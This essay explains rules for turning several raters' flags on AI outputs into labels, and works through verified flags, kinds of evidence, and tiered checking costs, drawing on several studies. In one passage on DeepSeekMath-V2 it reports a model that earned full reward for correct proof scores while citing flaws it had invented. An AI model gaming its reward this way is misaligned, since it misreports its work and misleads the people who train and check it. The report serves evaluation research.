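False flags can cluster too, because some sound outputs look wrong to most people, such as correct code that uses an unfamiliar trick. Suppose a tenth of sound outputs are like this and each rater flags them 55% of the time, while the false-flag rate on the rest is 5%. The average is still 10%, but the majority rule now wrongly marks 6% of sound outputs instead of 0.9%. The verified-flag rule wrongly marks 4.7%, so the majority rule loses its one advantage. This assumes that the adjudicator rejects false flags on the odd-looking outputs as often as on the rest. If the adjudicator instead accepts 90% of the flags on the odd-looking outputs, the verified-flag rule wrongly marks 12% of sound outputs.

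### Adjudicators who make the rater's mistake

An adjudicator adds little if the arguments that mislead raters also mislead the adjudicator. For instance, if the user had asked for any position of x, the list [1,2,2,2,3] would not show an error in the binary search, but an adjudicator who ran the code without rereading the request might still accept it as proof. If such mistakes raised u to 0.9, the verified-flag rule would wrongly mark 38% of sound outputs, almost as many as the any-flag rule.

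Comparing the two models in Aggarwal and Hu's work gives a rough idea of how much the choice of adjudicator matters. Among 94 tasks known to be fine, GPT flagged 17 and Claude flagged four, all of which GPT had also flagged. If the models had erred independently, they would have shared less than one false flag on average.

Suppose that GPT is the rater and Claude is the adjudicator, and that Claude accepts a flag only if it would have flagged the task too. Claude rejects 13 of GPT's 17 false flags and keeps 100 of its 105 correct ones, so it accepts 24% of false flags (u) and 95% of correct ones (v). With the roles reversed, GPT accepts all of Claude's flags, including the false ones, so the check filters out nothing. This only roughly approximates real adjudication, because the models judged the tasks separately and did not read each other's arguments. A real adjudicator would examine the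 rater's demonstration, which could make the rater's mistake easier to spot or easier to repeat.

The formula for the verified-flag rule also assumes that the adjudicator's decisions on different flags are independent. If three raters submit the same list for the same reason, a consistent adjudicator will accept all three demonstrations or reject all three. In the extreme case, where the adjudicator accepts or rejects all the flags on an output together, the catch rate is v times the any-flag rate, and the false-marking rate is u times the any-flag rate. In the example, these rates are 75% and 4.1%, instead of 79% and 4.9%.

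### Adding raters

Adding raters makes a majority vote worse at catching errors that most people miss. If each rater notices an error 30% of the time, five raters voting by majority catch 16% of flawed outputs, and fifteen catch only 5%. In a larger panel, the share of raters who flag the error tends to be closer to 30%, so it is less likely to exceed half.

The single-flag rules have the opposite problem, because each new rater can add false flags. With fifteen raters, the any-flag rule catches nearly every flawed output but wrongly marks 79% of the sound ones. The verified-flag rule catches 99% and wrongly marks 14%. Only 64% of its "contains an error" labels are right, down from 80% with five raters.

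The verified-flag rule therefore has a best number of raters, even ignoring cost. With the numbers used here, seven raters give the fewest wrong labels, 76 per thousand outputs, but five or nine would do almost as well. If the adjudicator is consistent in the way just described, extra raters do less harm, because the share of sound outputs wrongly marked cannot exceed u, or 10%. The share of flawed outputs caught also cannot exceed v.

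### When a majority vote is the better rule

When errors are easy to see, majority rule produces fewer wrong labels than the verified-flag rule. In the example, this happens when the detection rate is above about 70%, because most errors then get three flags and the majority still mislabels hardly any sound outputs. At a detection rate of 80%, majority rule gives 18 wrong labels per thousand outputs and the verified-flag rule gives 40.

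The majority rule also does better than the verified-flag rule when errors are rare, because the sound outputs that the adjudicator wrongly condemns then outnumber the extra errors found. In the example, this happens when fewer than about 6% of outputs are flawed. The advantage is modest, since at 5% only half of the majority rule's "contains an error" labels are right.

A weak adjudicator can also make the verified-flag rule less accurate than a majority, which happens if u rises above about 0.36 and nothing else changes. An adjudicator can't help with an error that nobody can prove, for which v is close to zero, but a majority can still record it if enough raters notice.

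These comparisons treat missing an error and wrongly marking a sound output as flawed as equally bad. In the example, the verified-flag rule catches 126 more flawed outputs per thousand than the majority rule does, but wrongly marks 32 more sound ones. A developer should prefer the majority rule only if wrongly marking a sound output does at least about four times as much harm as missing an error. That could be true where sound outputs are scarce and expensive to replace.

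The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference to the scores. *VABench* (2026), a test of spatial intelligence in AI systems, had three annotators judge each attempt against nine criteria. It compared majority vote with two other rules, one giving credit only when all three annotators agreed to it and the other when at least one did. Averaged over the nine criteria, no test condition's score under either rule differed from its majority-vote score by more than 6.25 points, and the same three conditions scored highest under all three rules. When raters agree this closely, an adjudicator has few disputes to settle, but the raters may agree because they all miss the same things.

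## What a rater must submit to prove an error

The chance that the adjudicator accepts a valid demonstration, v, depends heavily on what the rater submits, although the formulas for the verified-flag rule treat it as a fixed number. An adjudicator told only that the binary search "fails when x repeats" might test it on [1,2,2], get the correct answer and reject a correct flag.

### The parts of a demonstration

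A usable demonstration has five parts.

| Part | For the binary search |
| --- | --- |
| Exact location | The last branch, which returns `mid` as soon as it finds a match |
| Requirement violated | The user asked for the index of the first occurrence of x |
| Evidence | The list [1,2,2,2,3] and x = 2 |
| Expected and observed results | Expected 1, got 2 |
| Steps to repeat it | Run `find([1,2,2,2,3], 2)` |

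Raters can easily forget to state the requirement because it seems obvious to them. But an adjudicator who counts positions from 1 will find the first 2 at position 2, which is what the code returns, and will see no error.

The location of the error matters least when the output is code, because a wrong result proves the error whether or not anyone knows which line caused it. A developer who required raters to identify the right line would lose valid flags from those who found a failing input but misdiagnosed the cause. In a long prose answer, the adjudicator needs the location.

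What counts as evidence depends on the task. The forms below run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Output | Evidence | How the adjudicator checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | An input that gives a wrong result | Run the code |
| Mathematical claim about every case | One case in which it fails | Calculate |
| Response to an instruction | The instruction and the offending words | Compare them, or count by machine |
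| Factual claim | A passage that contradicts it | Find and read the passage |
| Text that contradicts itself | Two statements that can't both be true | Read both and draw the inference |
| Derivation or proof | The first false step, and why it is false | Follow the argument |

### Proofs that a machine can check

If a rater submits an input that makes the code fail, the adjudicator only has to run the code. Similarly, a rater can disprove a mathematical claim about every case with one counterexample. Suppose a response contains the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. This holds for the first forty values of n, so a rater who tries a dozen of them will find nothing wrong. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. To prove the error, the rater only has to submit that value of n and the factorization.

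Some instructions are just as easy to check. If the user asked for at most 100 words, a program can count the words. The developer may as well run it on every response rather than wait for a rater to object.

Running code doesn't show what it should have returned, though. If the input is a list of five numbers, a person can work that out from the request. A programming contest has to settle many such disputes within a couple of hours, so it also needs a program to determine the correct output.

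### Hacks on Codeforces

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, lets contestants break each other's programs with attacks called hacks. Its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, published the original rules, and their main elements still applied when the user qwexd wrote a guide to hacking around 2022.

When a contestant submits a program, the site first runs it on a few preliminary tests, which typically leave out the largest inputs and the corner cases. A contestant whose program passes may lock it, after which they can't replace it. In return, they can read the programs of the others in the same "room", a group of about 20, and look for inputs that make those programs fail.

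To hack a program, the contestant submits an input on which it should fail, or a second program that generates that input. The generator must produce the same input every time, so it can't use random numbers that depend on the clock. The site checks that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement. It then runs the target program and compares the output with that of a program the organisers trust. There are three possible verdicts:

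- "Invalid input" means that the input breaks the limits. Mirzayanov's rules simply ignored such attempts.
- "Unsuccessful hacking attempt" means that the target gave the right answer. The hacker loses 50 points.
- "Successful hacking attempt" means that the target gave a wrong answer, ran too long or failed in some other way. The hacker gains 100 points, so an attempt pays on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance, and the target's author loses the points for that problem.

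An author who has not locked the program may repair and resubmit it. The new version must then pass the hack that broke the old one, an input the author doesn't get to see.

If the binary search were a contest entry, the list [1,2,2,2,3] with x = 2 would be a successful hack, because the input is legal and the entry would return 2 where the organisers' program would return 1. The list [2,1,3] would be invalid even if the code failed on it, because the problem specifies a sorted list. An empty list sent against the repaired search would be invalid if the problem ruled out empty lists and unsuccessful if it allowed them.

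The hacker supplies only the evidence. The organisers provide the rest in advance: a problem statement that sets the requirement and a program that gives the expected result. No human has to judge the dispute or say where the bug is. Relying on this preparation limits how much of the system a developer could copy, because someone who asks a model for a new function rarely has a trusted program that computes the right answer, or a precise statement of which inputs are legal. Writing these takes work, and a mistake in either would produce wrong verdicts.

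A hack can also reveal errors in programs other than the one it was written to break. Some contests are followed by a 12-hour open phase in which hacks earn no points. According to a reply in a 2026 discussion started by the user portajohn, the site then adds the successful hacks to the main tests and judges every submission again. A developer could likewise use one rater's list to test every other response to the same request.

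Hacks often fail. In one 2014 round, according to figures published by the user kostka, none of the 49 attempts on the first problem succeeded, and three of 35 did on the second. Kostka explained that the preliminary tests were strong, so hackers had few faulty programs to find. Only 18 of the 2,211 programs that reached the final tests on the first problem were wrong, and 78 of 1,169 on the second. When fewer than one program in a hundred is faulty, even hackers who seldom misread code will mostly attack sound programs. Hacks "can really be a lottery", qwexd wrote, because a hack can succeed only if somebody in the room has made a mistake. The check kept the failed hacks from doing damage, since a program that gave the right answer kept its points. One old round with unusually good preliminary tests is weak evidence of success rates in general.

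### Quoting a source against a claim

When a rater quotes a passage to dispute a factual claim, the adjudicator has to find the passage, read it and decide whether it conflicts with the claim.

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) asked raters for this kind of evidence while building a test set for their method of detecting unsupported statements in AI-generated text. An AI system had answered questions from a collection of news articles. Four freelancers checked the claims in its answers, each against nine or ten articles, and one of the researchers checked them separately with access to the whole collection.

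A rater could label a claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking sufficient evidence. Every label except the last required at least one direct quotation. Raters put any commentary in a separate column, so the quotations had to justify the label without it.

The instructions told raters to ask what must be true for the entire claim to be true. For example, the claim that, as of 2021, India had overtaken China as the most populous country has three parts: India came to have the largest population, this had happened by 2021, and China had the largest population before. An article that dates the change to 2022 refutes the claim, even if it confirms the other two parts. A rater can therefore refute a claim with one quotation, but needs quotations that cover every part to support it. If the articles give no date, the claim is unsupported but not refuted.

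Metropolitansky and Larson required evidence but still used the majority label for 81% of the 560 claims. They used the researcher's label for the rest, in some cases because the freelancers had missed relevant evidence. If only one freelancer found a refuting passage, the others could have outvoted them unless the researcher stepped in.

The raters also did not agree closely, even with the quotations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 across the five raters, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.68 for claims where no rater reported being uncertain. Some disagreements were mistakes, but others came from reasonable differences in how raters read the claim or the evidence. No group worked without quotations, so we can't tell from these figures whether requiring them helped.

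### Computing the label from the evidence

In *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026), annotators never choose a label. Liu and Zhao studied whether past conversations support the notes that AI agents keep about them. Their annotators were instances of AI models, though a human review of a sample matched the labels 96.0% of the time. Human raters could follow the same procedure.

The procedure starts by splitting each note into everything that must hold for the note to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires a move, a new job and a causal link between them. Before looking at any evidence, the annotator decides whether each requirement is clear enough to be true or false. The annotator then answers whether some of the passages establish the requirement, and whether some establish its opposite. Each "yes" must come with the smallest set of passages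 that is enough to establish that answer. A fixed table turns the answers into a label.

| What the annotator finds | Label |
| --- | --- |
| The requirement is too unclear to be true or false | Ambiguous |
| Some passages establish it and none establish its opposite | Supported |
| Some passages establish its opposite and none establish it | Contradicted |
| No passages establish either | Insufficient evidence |
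| Some passages establish it and some establish its opposite | Ambiguous |

This makes the result less sensitive to how the instructions are worded. When Liu and Zhao revised the wording, labels that annotators chose directly had a stability of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 to 0.91 for the answers to the three questions. The procedure also narrows disputes. If two annotators differ, an adjudicator answers the same questions without knowing who gave which answer, and the table gives the label.

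Under the instructions, a passage contradicts a statement only if both concern the same subject, event and time. This rule would prevent a common kind of false flag. For example, a 2019 article that names a company's chief executive doesn't refute a response that names her successor, so a rater who quotes a source should give its date.

The results also suggest that contradicting passages can be scarce. Of 631 requirements with final labels, only four were contradicted. Yet 78 of the 391 notes in the main comparison were unsupported or contradicted. Most faulty notes made claims that the conversations neither supported nor contradicted. One note described a user as actively building a sports academy, when she had only said she hoped to found one.

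A developer could accept "no source supports this" as proof of an error, but it is much weaker evidence than a contradiction. Liu and Zhao's notes came with citations, but the cited passages didn't adequately support about half of the notes. A search of the earlier conversations then found support for about 60% of that half, so a rater who had flagged every note with inadequate citations would have been wrong more often than right. The problem was milder for Metropolitansky and Larson, where 13% of the claims required articles that the freelancers didn't have. A rater who relies on the absence of support should at least list the places searched, so that the adjudicator can judge how thorough the search was.

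### Errors within the response

A rater can prove some errors without an outside source. If a user asks for a recipe without nuts and the response lists toasted almonds, the rater can quote the request and the ingredient. The adjudicator needs both quotations because the almonds are an error only in light of the request. Omissions are harder to prove. If the user asked for cooking times and the response gives none, the rater can quote only the request, and the adjudicator has to read the whole recipe to confirm that the times are missing.

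A response can also contradict itself. Suppose it says that a company started in 1998 and, several paragraphs later, that the company celebrated its twentieth anniversary in 2012. At least one of these statements is wrong, and the rater doesn't have to find out which to prove that the response contains an error. It helps to add that 1998 + 20 = 2018, because the contradiction is easy to miss without the sum.

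### The first false step

If no test exposes an error in a derivation and no source discusses it, the rater has to name the step and explain why it is false, and the adjudicator has to follow the argument.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) define such an error in detail in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 AI-written solutions to 79 hard physics questions, all in numbered steps. For each solution, they recorded the earliest step that contained a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's earlier reasoning. A plausible but unproven claim doesn't count as an error, and neither does an approach that the model tries and then abandons. A false statement counts even if it doesn't affect the final answer or the model later corrects it.

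In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, the problem gives a body's starting height as R, but step 2 of the solution uses 2R, and the later steps use that value consistently. Step 7 contains a separate mistake, which determines the final number, but the first false step is step 2. Identifying the first false step spares annotators from judging which mistake caused the wrong answer, a judgement that Yeadon and colleagues considered less reliable. Checking only the final answer would have missed the errors in 24 of the 237 solutions, which reached the right answer despite a false step.

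People agree on whether a solution contains an error much more often than they agree on where it is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently checked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The main study compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between AI models. When both labels specified a step, it was the same step 51% of the time.

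The verified-flag rule can tolerate some of this disagreement, because the label "contains an error" needs only one false step. A rater who names step 7 in the example has proved an error too. The disagreement would be more worrying if many annotators were naming sound steps, which the agreement figures can't rule out. Looking for the earliest mistake also helps in practice, because a later step may follow correctly from a false one, and an adjudicator who checks it in isolation could reject the flag.

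Raters can sometimes prove an error with a calculation instead of an argument. If a step uses √(x²) = x for every real number x, the rater can submit x = −3, for which the left side is 3 and the right side is −3. The adjudicator then only has to confirm that the step applies the equation to negative numbers, without following the whole derivation.

### Whether giving reasons improves judgement

In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items by deciding whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they gave, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

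In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators did not approve 11% of their own explanations. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still approved their own explanation for it, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one such label.

In one item, the text says that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two of the other three annotators later accepted that explanation, but the annotator who wrote it rejected it. The text gives only a lowest price, so it doesn't rule out $5. An adjudicator who accepts explanations because they sound reasonable could make the same mistake as the two who accepted this one.

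Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 after removing labels that the annotators who gave them no longer approved, and to 0.69 when only labels approved by most of the other annotators remained. But removing disputed labels tends to increase agreement whether or not the remaining labels are correct. The annotators had also read each other's reasons before they changed their minds, so the improvement may not have come from having to write their own.

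Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round, or three minutes per item, and about 15 hours on the second, or 28 seconds per explanation. Nobody labelled the items without explaining the labels, so it is unclear how much of the three minutes was spent on explanations.

### When the burden of proof keeps raters silent

A rater who notices an error but doesn't take the time to prove it leaves the label unchanged. Something like this may happen on Codeforces. In the 2014 round, hackers broke three programs on the second problem, and the final tests caught another 78. Contestants had good reasons not to look harder. They had to lock their own programs first, they could see only their own room, and they might have earned more points by spending the time on another problem. The guide by qwexd advises contestants not to hack if they think they can solve more problems. The figures don't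 show how many contestants suspected a bug and decided not to pursue it.

Suppose that, in the example with five raters, half of those who think they have found an error, rightly or wrongly, never submit a demonstration. The verified-flag rule then catches 52% of flawed outputs instead of 79%, and wrong labels rise from 81 to 117 per thousand. Majority rule, which requires no proof, produces 174 wrong labels per thousand. The verified-flag rule would do worse than that only if fewer than about one in eight of these raters submitted a demonstration.

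The effort of proving an error may also deter false flags more than true ones, which would make the rule look better than it does here. For example, the rater who believed that the repaired search crashed on an empty list would have had to run it to fill in the observed result. It would not have crashed, so the rater would have had nothing to submit.

Requiring proof does the most harm when another label takes less work. In Metropolitansky and Larson's design, a tired rater could choose "insufficient evidence", which required no quotation, instead of searching for the passage that refuted the claim. This choice didn't affect the final labels, because they merged both labels into "not fully supported". Under the verified-flag rule, the easier choice is to approve the output, which can change the final label.

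## Who checks the proof, and what checking costs

A proof must be checked before it can decide a label. Running a test automatically costs almost nothing, but having a doctor check a proof is expensive. It makes sense to start with the cheapest check that might settle a flag, and to use more expensive checks only for flags that remain unsettled.

### Three tiers

Every flag starts with an automatic check. If the output is code, a program runs the rater's input and compares the result with the one the rater reported. If the rater quoted a source, the program searches the source for the quoted words. It also checks that the response contains the passage the rater objects to, and merges flags that rest on the same evidence so that nobody has to review it more than once. The program can miss a quotation because of a typo or a changed web page, so raters should get one chance to correct it.

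An automatic check can reject many flags but can seldom confirm one, because it shows what the code returns, not what the user wanted. Codeforces is an exception, since the organisers' own program provides the correct output for comparison.

The flags that pass go to a trained checker, who reads the request and decides whether the evidence shows an error. For the binary search, the checker must notice the word "first". For a quotation, the checker reads the surrounding text to see whether it concerns the same person, event and date as the disputed claim. The checker needs training in the rules of evidence but no degree in medicine or physics. The checker can accept the flag, reject it or answer "can't tell".

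Experts check the flags that depend on specialist knowledge, such as whether a disease causes a certain symptom or whether a step in a derivation is valid. If two experts disagree, a panel can discuss the flag and decide.

### When a flag should move up

A flag should go to the next tier if a checker answers "can't tell" or two checkers disagree. But a checker who is confident and wrong won't ask for help, so the developer should also send experts a random sample of the verdicts that checkers felt sure about.

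Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a two-tier system in which AI models judged which of two responses was better. JEV, a cheap model that gives a probability with each verdict, judged all 1,610 pairs. The 31% it was unsure about went to GPT-6, which costs about 277 times as much per judgement. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The cost was more than 31%, presumably because the hard pairs took GPT-6 more work. A developer budgeting for experts should likewise assume that the experts will mostly see hard flags.

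The savings depend on how much the cheap tier can settle. On two harder sets of questions, 74% of the pairs went to GPT-6, and the system saved only a quarter of the fee. Even when JEV's confidence was at least 90%, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs in which the better response was more elaborate and on 7.9% of pairs in which the worse response was more elaborate. A polished but invalid demonstration might impress a human checker in the same way, and the flag would then reach an expert only through the random sample.

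### Stopping at the first accepted flag

One accepted demonstration is enough to label an output "contains an error", so the adjudicator can stop there. After a rejection, the adjudicator has to check any remaining flags, because they may concern different errors.

Suppose again that 20% of outputs are flawed, that five raters each flag 30% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, and that adjudicators accept 90% of valid demonstrations and 10% of invalid ones. A hundred outputs then produce about 70 flags, 30 on the 20 flawed outputs and 40 on the 80 sound ones. Without stopping, the adjudicator makes np = 1.5 checks per flawed output. With stopping, each output has at most one acceptance, and each check of a valid flag has probability v of producing it, so the expected number of checks is

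[1 − (1 − pv)^n] / v

which is about 0.88. The total for the 100 outputs falls from 70 checks to about 57. Almost all of the savings come from flawed outputs, since the adjudicator rarely accepts a flag on a sound one.

If checking stops once one flag is accepted, an unchecked flag might have proved a more serious error, and there is no verdict on which to base its rater's payment. Checking flags one at a time also takes longer. A reasonable compromise is to run all the automatic checks at once, since they need few resources, and then send the flags that pass to the checker one at a time, starting with the easiest to check.

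### What it costs to check 100 outputs

If adjudicators check every flag, the cost is

N × (c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃)

where N is the number of flags, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of an automatic check, a checker's verdict and an expert's verdict, and s₂ and s₃ are the shares of flags that reach the checker and the expert. In this invented example, half of the 70 flags reach the checker and a tenth reach the expert.

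| Tier | Flags | Cost per flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic check | 70 | $0.10 | $7 |
| Trained checker | 35 | $4 | $140 |
| Expert | 7 | $40 | $280 |
| All tiers | | | $427 |

Having an expert read all 100 outputs at $40 each would cost $4,000. Stopping at the first accepted flag would save about another $80, assuming the skipped flags would have cost the average amount to check. The expert sees only seven flags but accounts for two-thirds of the bill, so the total depends more on the share of flags that reach the expert than on the price of the cheaper checks. Doubling that share to 20% would raise the total to $707.

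The rates are plausible for short answers. Cecil and Freedman paid fact-checkers $30 an hour and doctors $130 an hour, so $4 buys eight minutes of a fact-checker's time and $40 buys about 18 minutes of a doctor's. Checking software takes longer. When Oliva and colleagues judged 840 programming tasks by hand, with two annotators per task, each judgement typically took 20 to 40 minutes, and getting to know a new project could take up to two hours. The work took about 882 person-hours, and they estimated that using a moderator to resolve disagreements would have added 25% to that. These annotators judged whole tasks, which should take longer than checking one specific flag. But if the checker in the example needed half an hour per flag, at $15 each, the total would be $812.

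The comparison with the expert leaves out the raters' pay. Five raters make 500 judgements, none of which are needed if an expert reads everything. If each judgement costs more than about $7.15, or 14 minutes at $30 an hour, paying the raters and checking their flags costs more than the expert. A developer who already pays raters to compare responses can treat the $427 for checking flags as the only extra cost, but one who hires them just to find errors must also count their pay.

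Escalation alone would not reverse the comparison here. Even if all 70 flags went through all three tiers, checking them would cost $3,087. But if raters also flagged 16% of sound outputs instead of 10%, there would be 94 flags, and checking them would cost about $4,145. Long outputs, on which one rater may file several flags, could have the same effect.

The verified-flag rule would also find more of the flawed outputs. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors. At that rate, the expert who reads everything would find about nine of the 20 flawed outputs, while the verified-flag rule would find about 16.

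### Doctors and fact-checkers as adjudicators

MDHJudgments, a dataset that Cecil and Freedman published in September 2026, shows in more detail how adjudicators behave. It contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, divided into short sections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors. GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same sections.

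Adjudicators judged 834 contested sections. Annotators had disagreed with each other on 402 of them. In another 389, GPT-5 had found an error that the annotators had missed, and in eight, the annotators had found an error that GPT-5 had missed. In the remaining 35, the dataset's developers had tried to plant an error and nobody had found one. At least one doctor and one fact-checker judged each section. The doctors relied on their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to look for a reliable source and copy the sentences that best supported their verdict.

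| | Doctors | Fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sections with an error | 692 | 596 |
| Sections without an error | 120 | 172 |
| Sections on which adjudicators of this type disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement when two judged the same section | 81% | 67% |
| First judgements of "needs more research" | 12% | 35% |

The annotators unanimously marked an error in only six sections. A single annotator caught 21% of the errors according to the doctors' verdicts and 20% according to the fact-checkers'. The doctors confirmed 87% of the errors that annotators marked, and the fact-checkers confirmed 75%.

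According to the doctors' verdicts, the medical professionals among the annotators caught only 12% of errors, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups read different sections, so these rates are not directly comparable. But the professionals did not have to look anything up, while the others had to find at least one source for each answer. Having an expert read every output from memory may be a poor use of $4,000.

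Some of the missed errors are due to a change in standard. The annotators did not have to check references, but the doctors were told to count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy.

The doctors' 81% agreement is barely above what chance would produce. Two doctors judged 114 of the sections, and 89% of their verdicts were "error". If they had given that share of "error" verdicts at random, they would have agreed about 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. The same calculation for the fact-checkers gives about 0.15. The doctors cost more than four times as much per hour, but these figures don't show that they judged individual sections more consistently. The two doctors agreed that there was no error in only two of the 114 sections, so the sample provides little evidence of how well doctors reject false flags.

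The two kinds of adjudicator also sometimes disagreed with each other. One chatbot answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue. An annotator objected that this is not known to happen in teenagers. The doctor found no error, while the fact-checker treated the lack of evidence for the claim as a sign of fabrication. A developer who uses both needs to decide in advance whose verdict counts, or send such cases to a panel.

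### Comments that changed the doctors' minds

The doctors first judged each section without seeing the comments from annotators and GPT-5. They found an error in 65% of these judgements and none in 22%, and in 12% they said they needed to do more research. After reading the comments, they changed almost all of the undecided judgements to "error", along with about a third of those that had found none.

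Some of these changes were clearly improvements. One section listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The doctor at first saw no error, but then read GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis is limited to the colon and does not typically cause greasy stools. The doctor replied, "I was initially wrong", and added that the colon lies well past the point where the body absorbs fat.

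But the question that the doctors answered after reading the comments began "Assuming the comments are correct". Comments that the doctors did not have to verify therefore decided about a fifth of all the judgements. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could have undue influence. Under the verified-flag rule, the adjudicator has to establish whether the comment is correct. A doctor who needs to do research to establish this should do it or pass the flag to someone who will.

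Cecil and Freedman also tested the method on MedExpert, a separate set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had passed, and doctors found errors in 51 of them (78%). The annotators had flagged another 59 sections that GPT-5 passed, and doctors confirmed errors in only 32 of those (54%). The 78% doesn't measure how often the annotators missed errors they were asked to find, because they had a narrower idea of what counted as an error, and some of the additional errors concerned harmless details, such as the use of stirrups during amniocentesis.

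### What the adjudicator should not see

The adjudicator needs to see the request, the output and the demonstration, but should not see how many raters approved the output, their names or their past records.

The vote count is harder to ignore because it is evidence. In the example with five raters, an output with exactly one flag is flawed 22% of the time, hardly more often than an output chosen at random. An adjudicator who knew that four of the five raters had approved would have a good statistical reason to doubt the fifth. But relying on the count would bring back majority rule for the errors that only one rater notices, and the count adds nothing once the adjudicator has run the code and read the request.

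Cecil and Freedman came close to this. They told adjudicators that some earlier reviewers had found errors and others had not, but did not say how many, or whether a comment came from a person or from GPT-5.

It also helps if adjudicators form their own opinion before they read anyone else's. OpenAI used this approach in July 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five experienced software engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. They had to base their labels and severity ratings on concrete evidence, and they escalated disagreements and low-confidence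 cases.

The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 87% of those that the filter had flagged. In a parallel review, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the kinds of fault that the agents' review identified. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review.

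OpenAI takes the lower count as a sign that the agents' review was conservative, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That may be right, but the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, so a habit of agreeing with the filter would also have produced a high count. They did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed. This reduced the work from 3,655 reviews to 1,430, but any broken tasks among those 445 remain uncounted.

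A developer can apply the same principle to a single flag. For the binary search, the adjudicator could first see only the request, the list and the value of x, and write down what the code should return before seeing the rater's expected answer. An adjudicator who has already written "1" is unlikely to accept a wrong expected answer just because the rater explains it well.

### More than one checker per flag

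Most raters miss subtle errors, so majority voting is a bad way to find them. It can still work well for checking a flag, because each checker knows where to look and is more likely than not to be right. If three checkers err independently and each is as accurate as the adjudicator in the five-rater example, their majority accepts 97% of the valid demonstrations and 3% of the invalid ones. This reduces wrong labels in that example from 81 to 47 per thousand.

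Two checkers can judge each flag separately, with a third voting only if they disagree, since a third vote cannot change the verdict when the first two agree. This takes an average of 2.18 checks per flag instead of three. In the example with 100 outputs, it raises the cost from $427 to about $592.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, combined single objections and majority votes in this way to label mathematical proofs. They worked at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and used AI models in place of human raters and checkers. The procedure works as follows:

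1. A model writes n independent analyses of a proof. Each lists any flaws and gives the proof a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes m separate checks of whether the flaw exists and justifies the score. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.

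3. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that at least k analyses with that score are valid.

4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof scores 1. Anything else goes to human experts or out of the dataset.

With k = 1, this is close to the verified-flag rule. One analysis can override all the others, but only if its objection passes the check.

Shao and colleagues added the check because their model, trained to match human experts' scores, could score a flawed proof correctly and earn full reward while citing a flaw it had invented. A rater whose pay depends only on the final label could do the same. After the researchers also began rewarding the model for identifying genuine flaws, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. A model trained to check the analyses measured this improvement,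 so the evidence is not fully independent.

Shao and colleagues also argue that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the automated procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. This result shows little about human checkers, except that the procedure is workable.

### Experts who discuss their disagreements

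A panel of experts can also discuss a case until its members agree, which may turn up errors that a majority of the same experts missed. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied this with photographs of the retina in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three specialists separately graded 1,813 images for diabetic eye damage, on a five-step scale from none to the most advanced. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

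The consensus grade was moderate or worse for 210 images. A majority vote of the specialists' original grades had identified 185 of these (88.1%) and missed 25, including 22 that it had graded as showing no disease. Discussion also lowered ten images from a majority grade of moderate or worse to a grade below moderate, so the specialists did not simply adopt the most severe grade any of them had given.

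Krause and colleagues examined why majorities go wrong. A specialist reviewed 193 images on which the majority of three other eye doctors disagreed with the specialists' consensus. In 36% of them, the main reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. One person can prove this kind of error by pointing to a spot on the image. Another 20% involved artifacts that look like disease, such as specks of dust on the lens.

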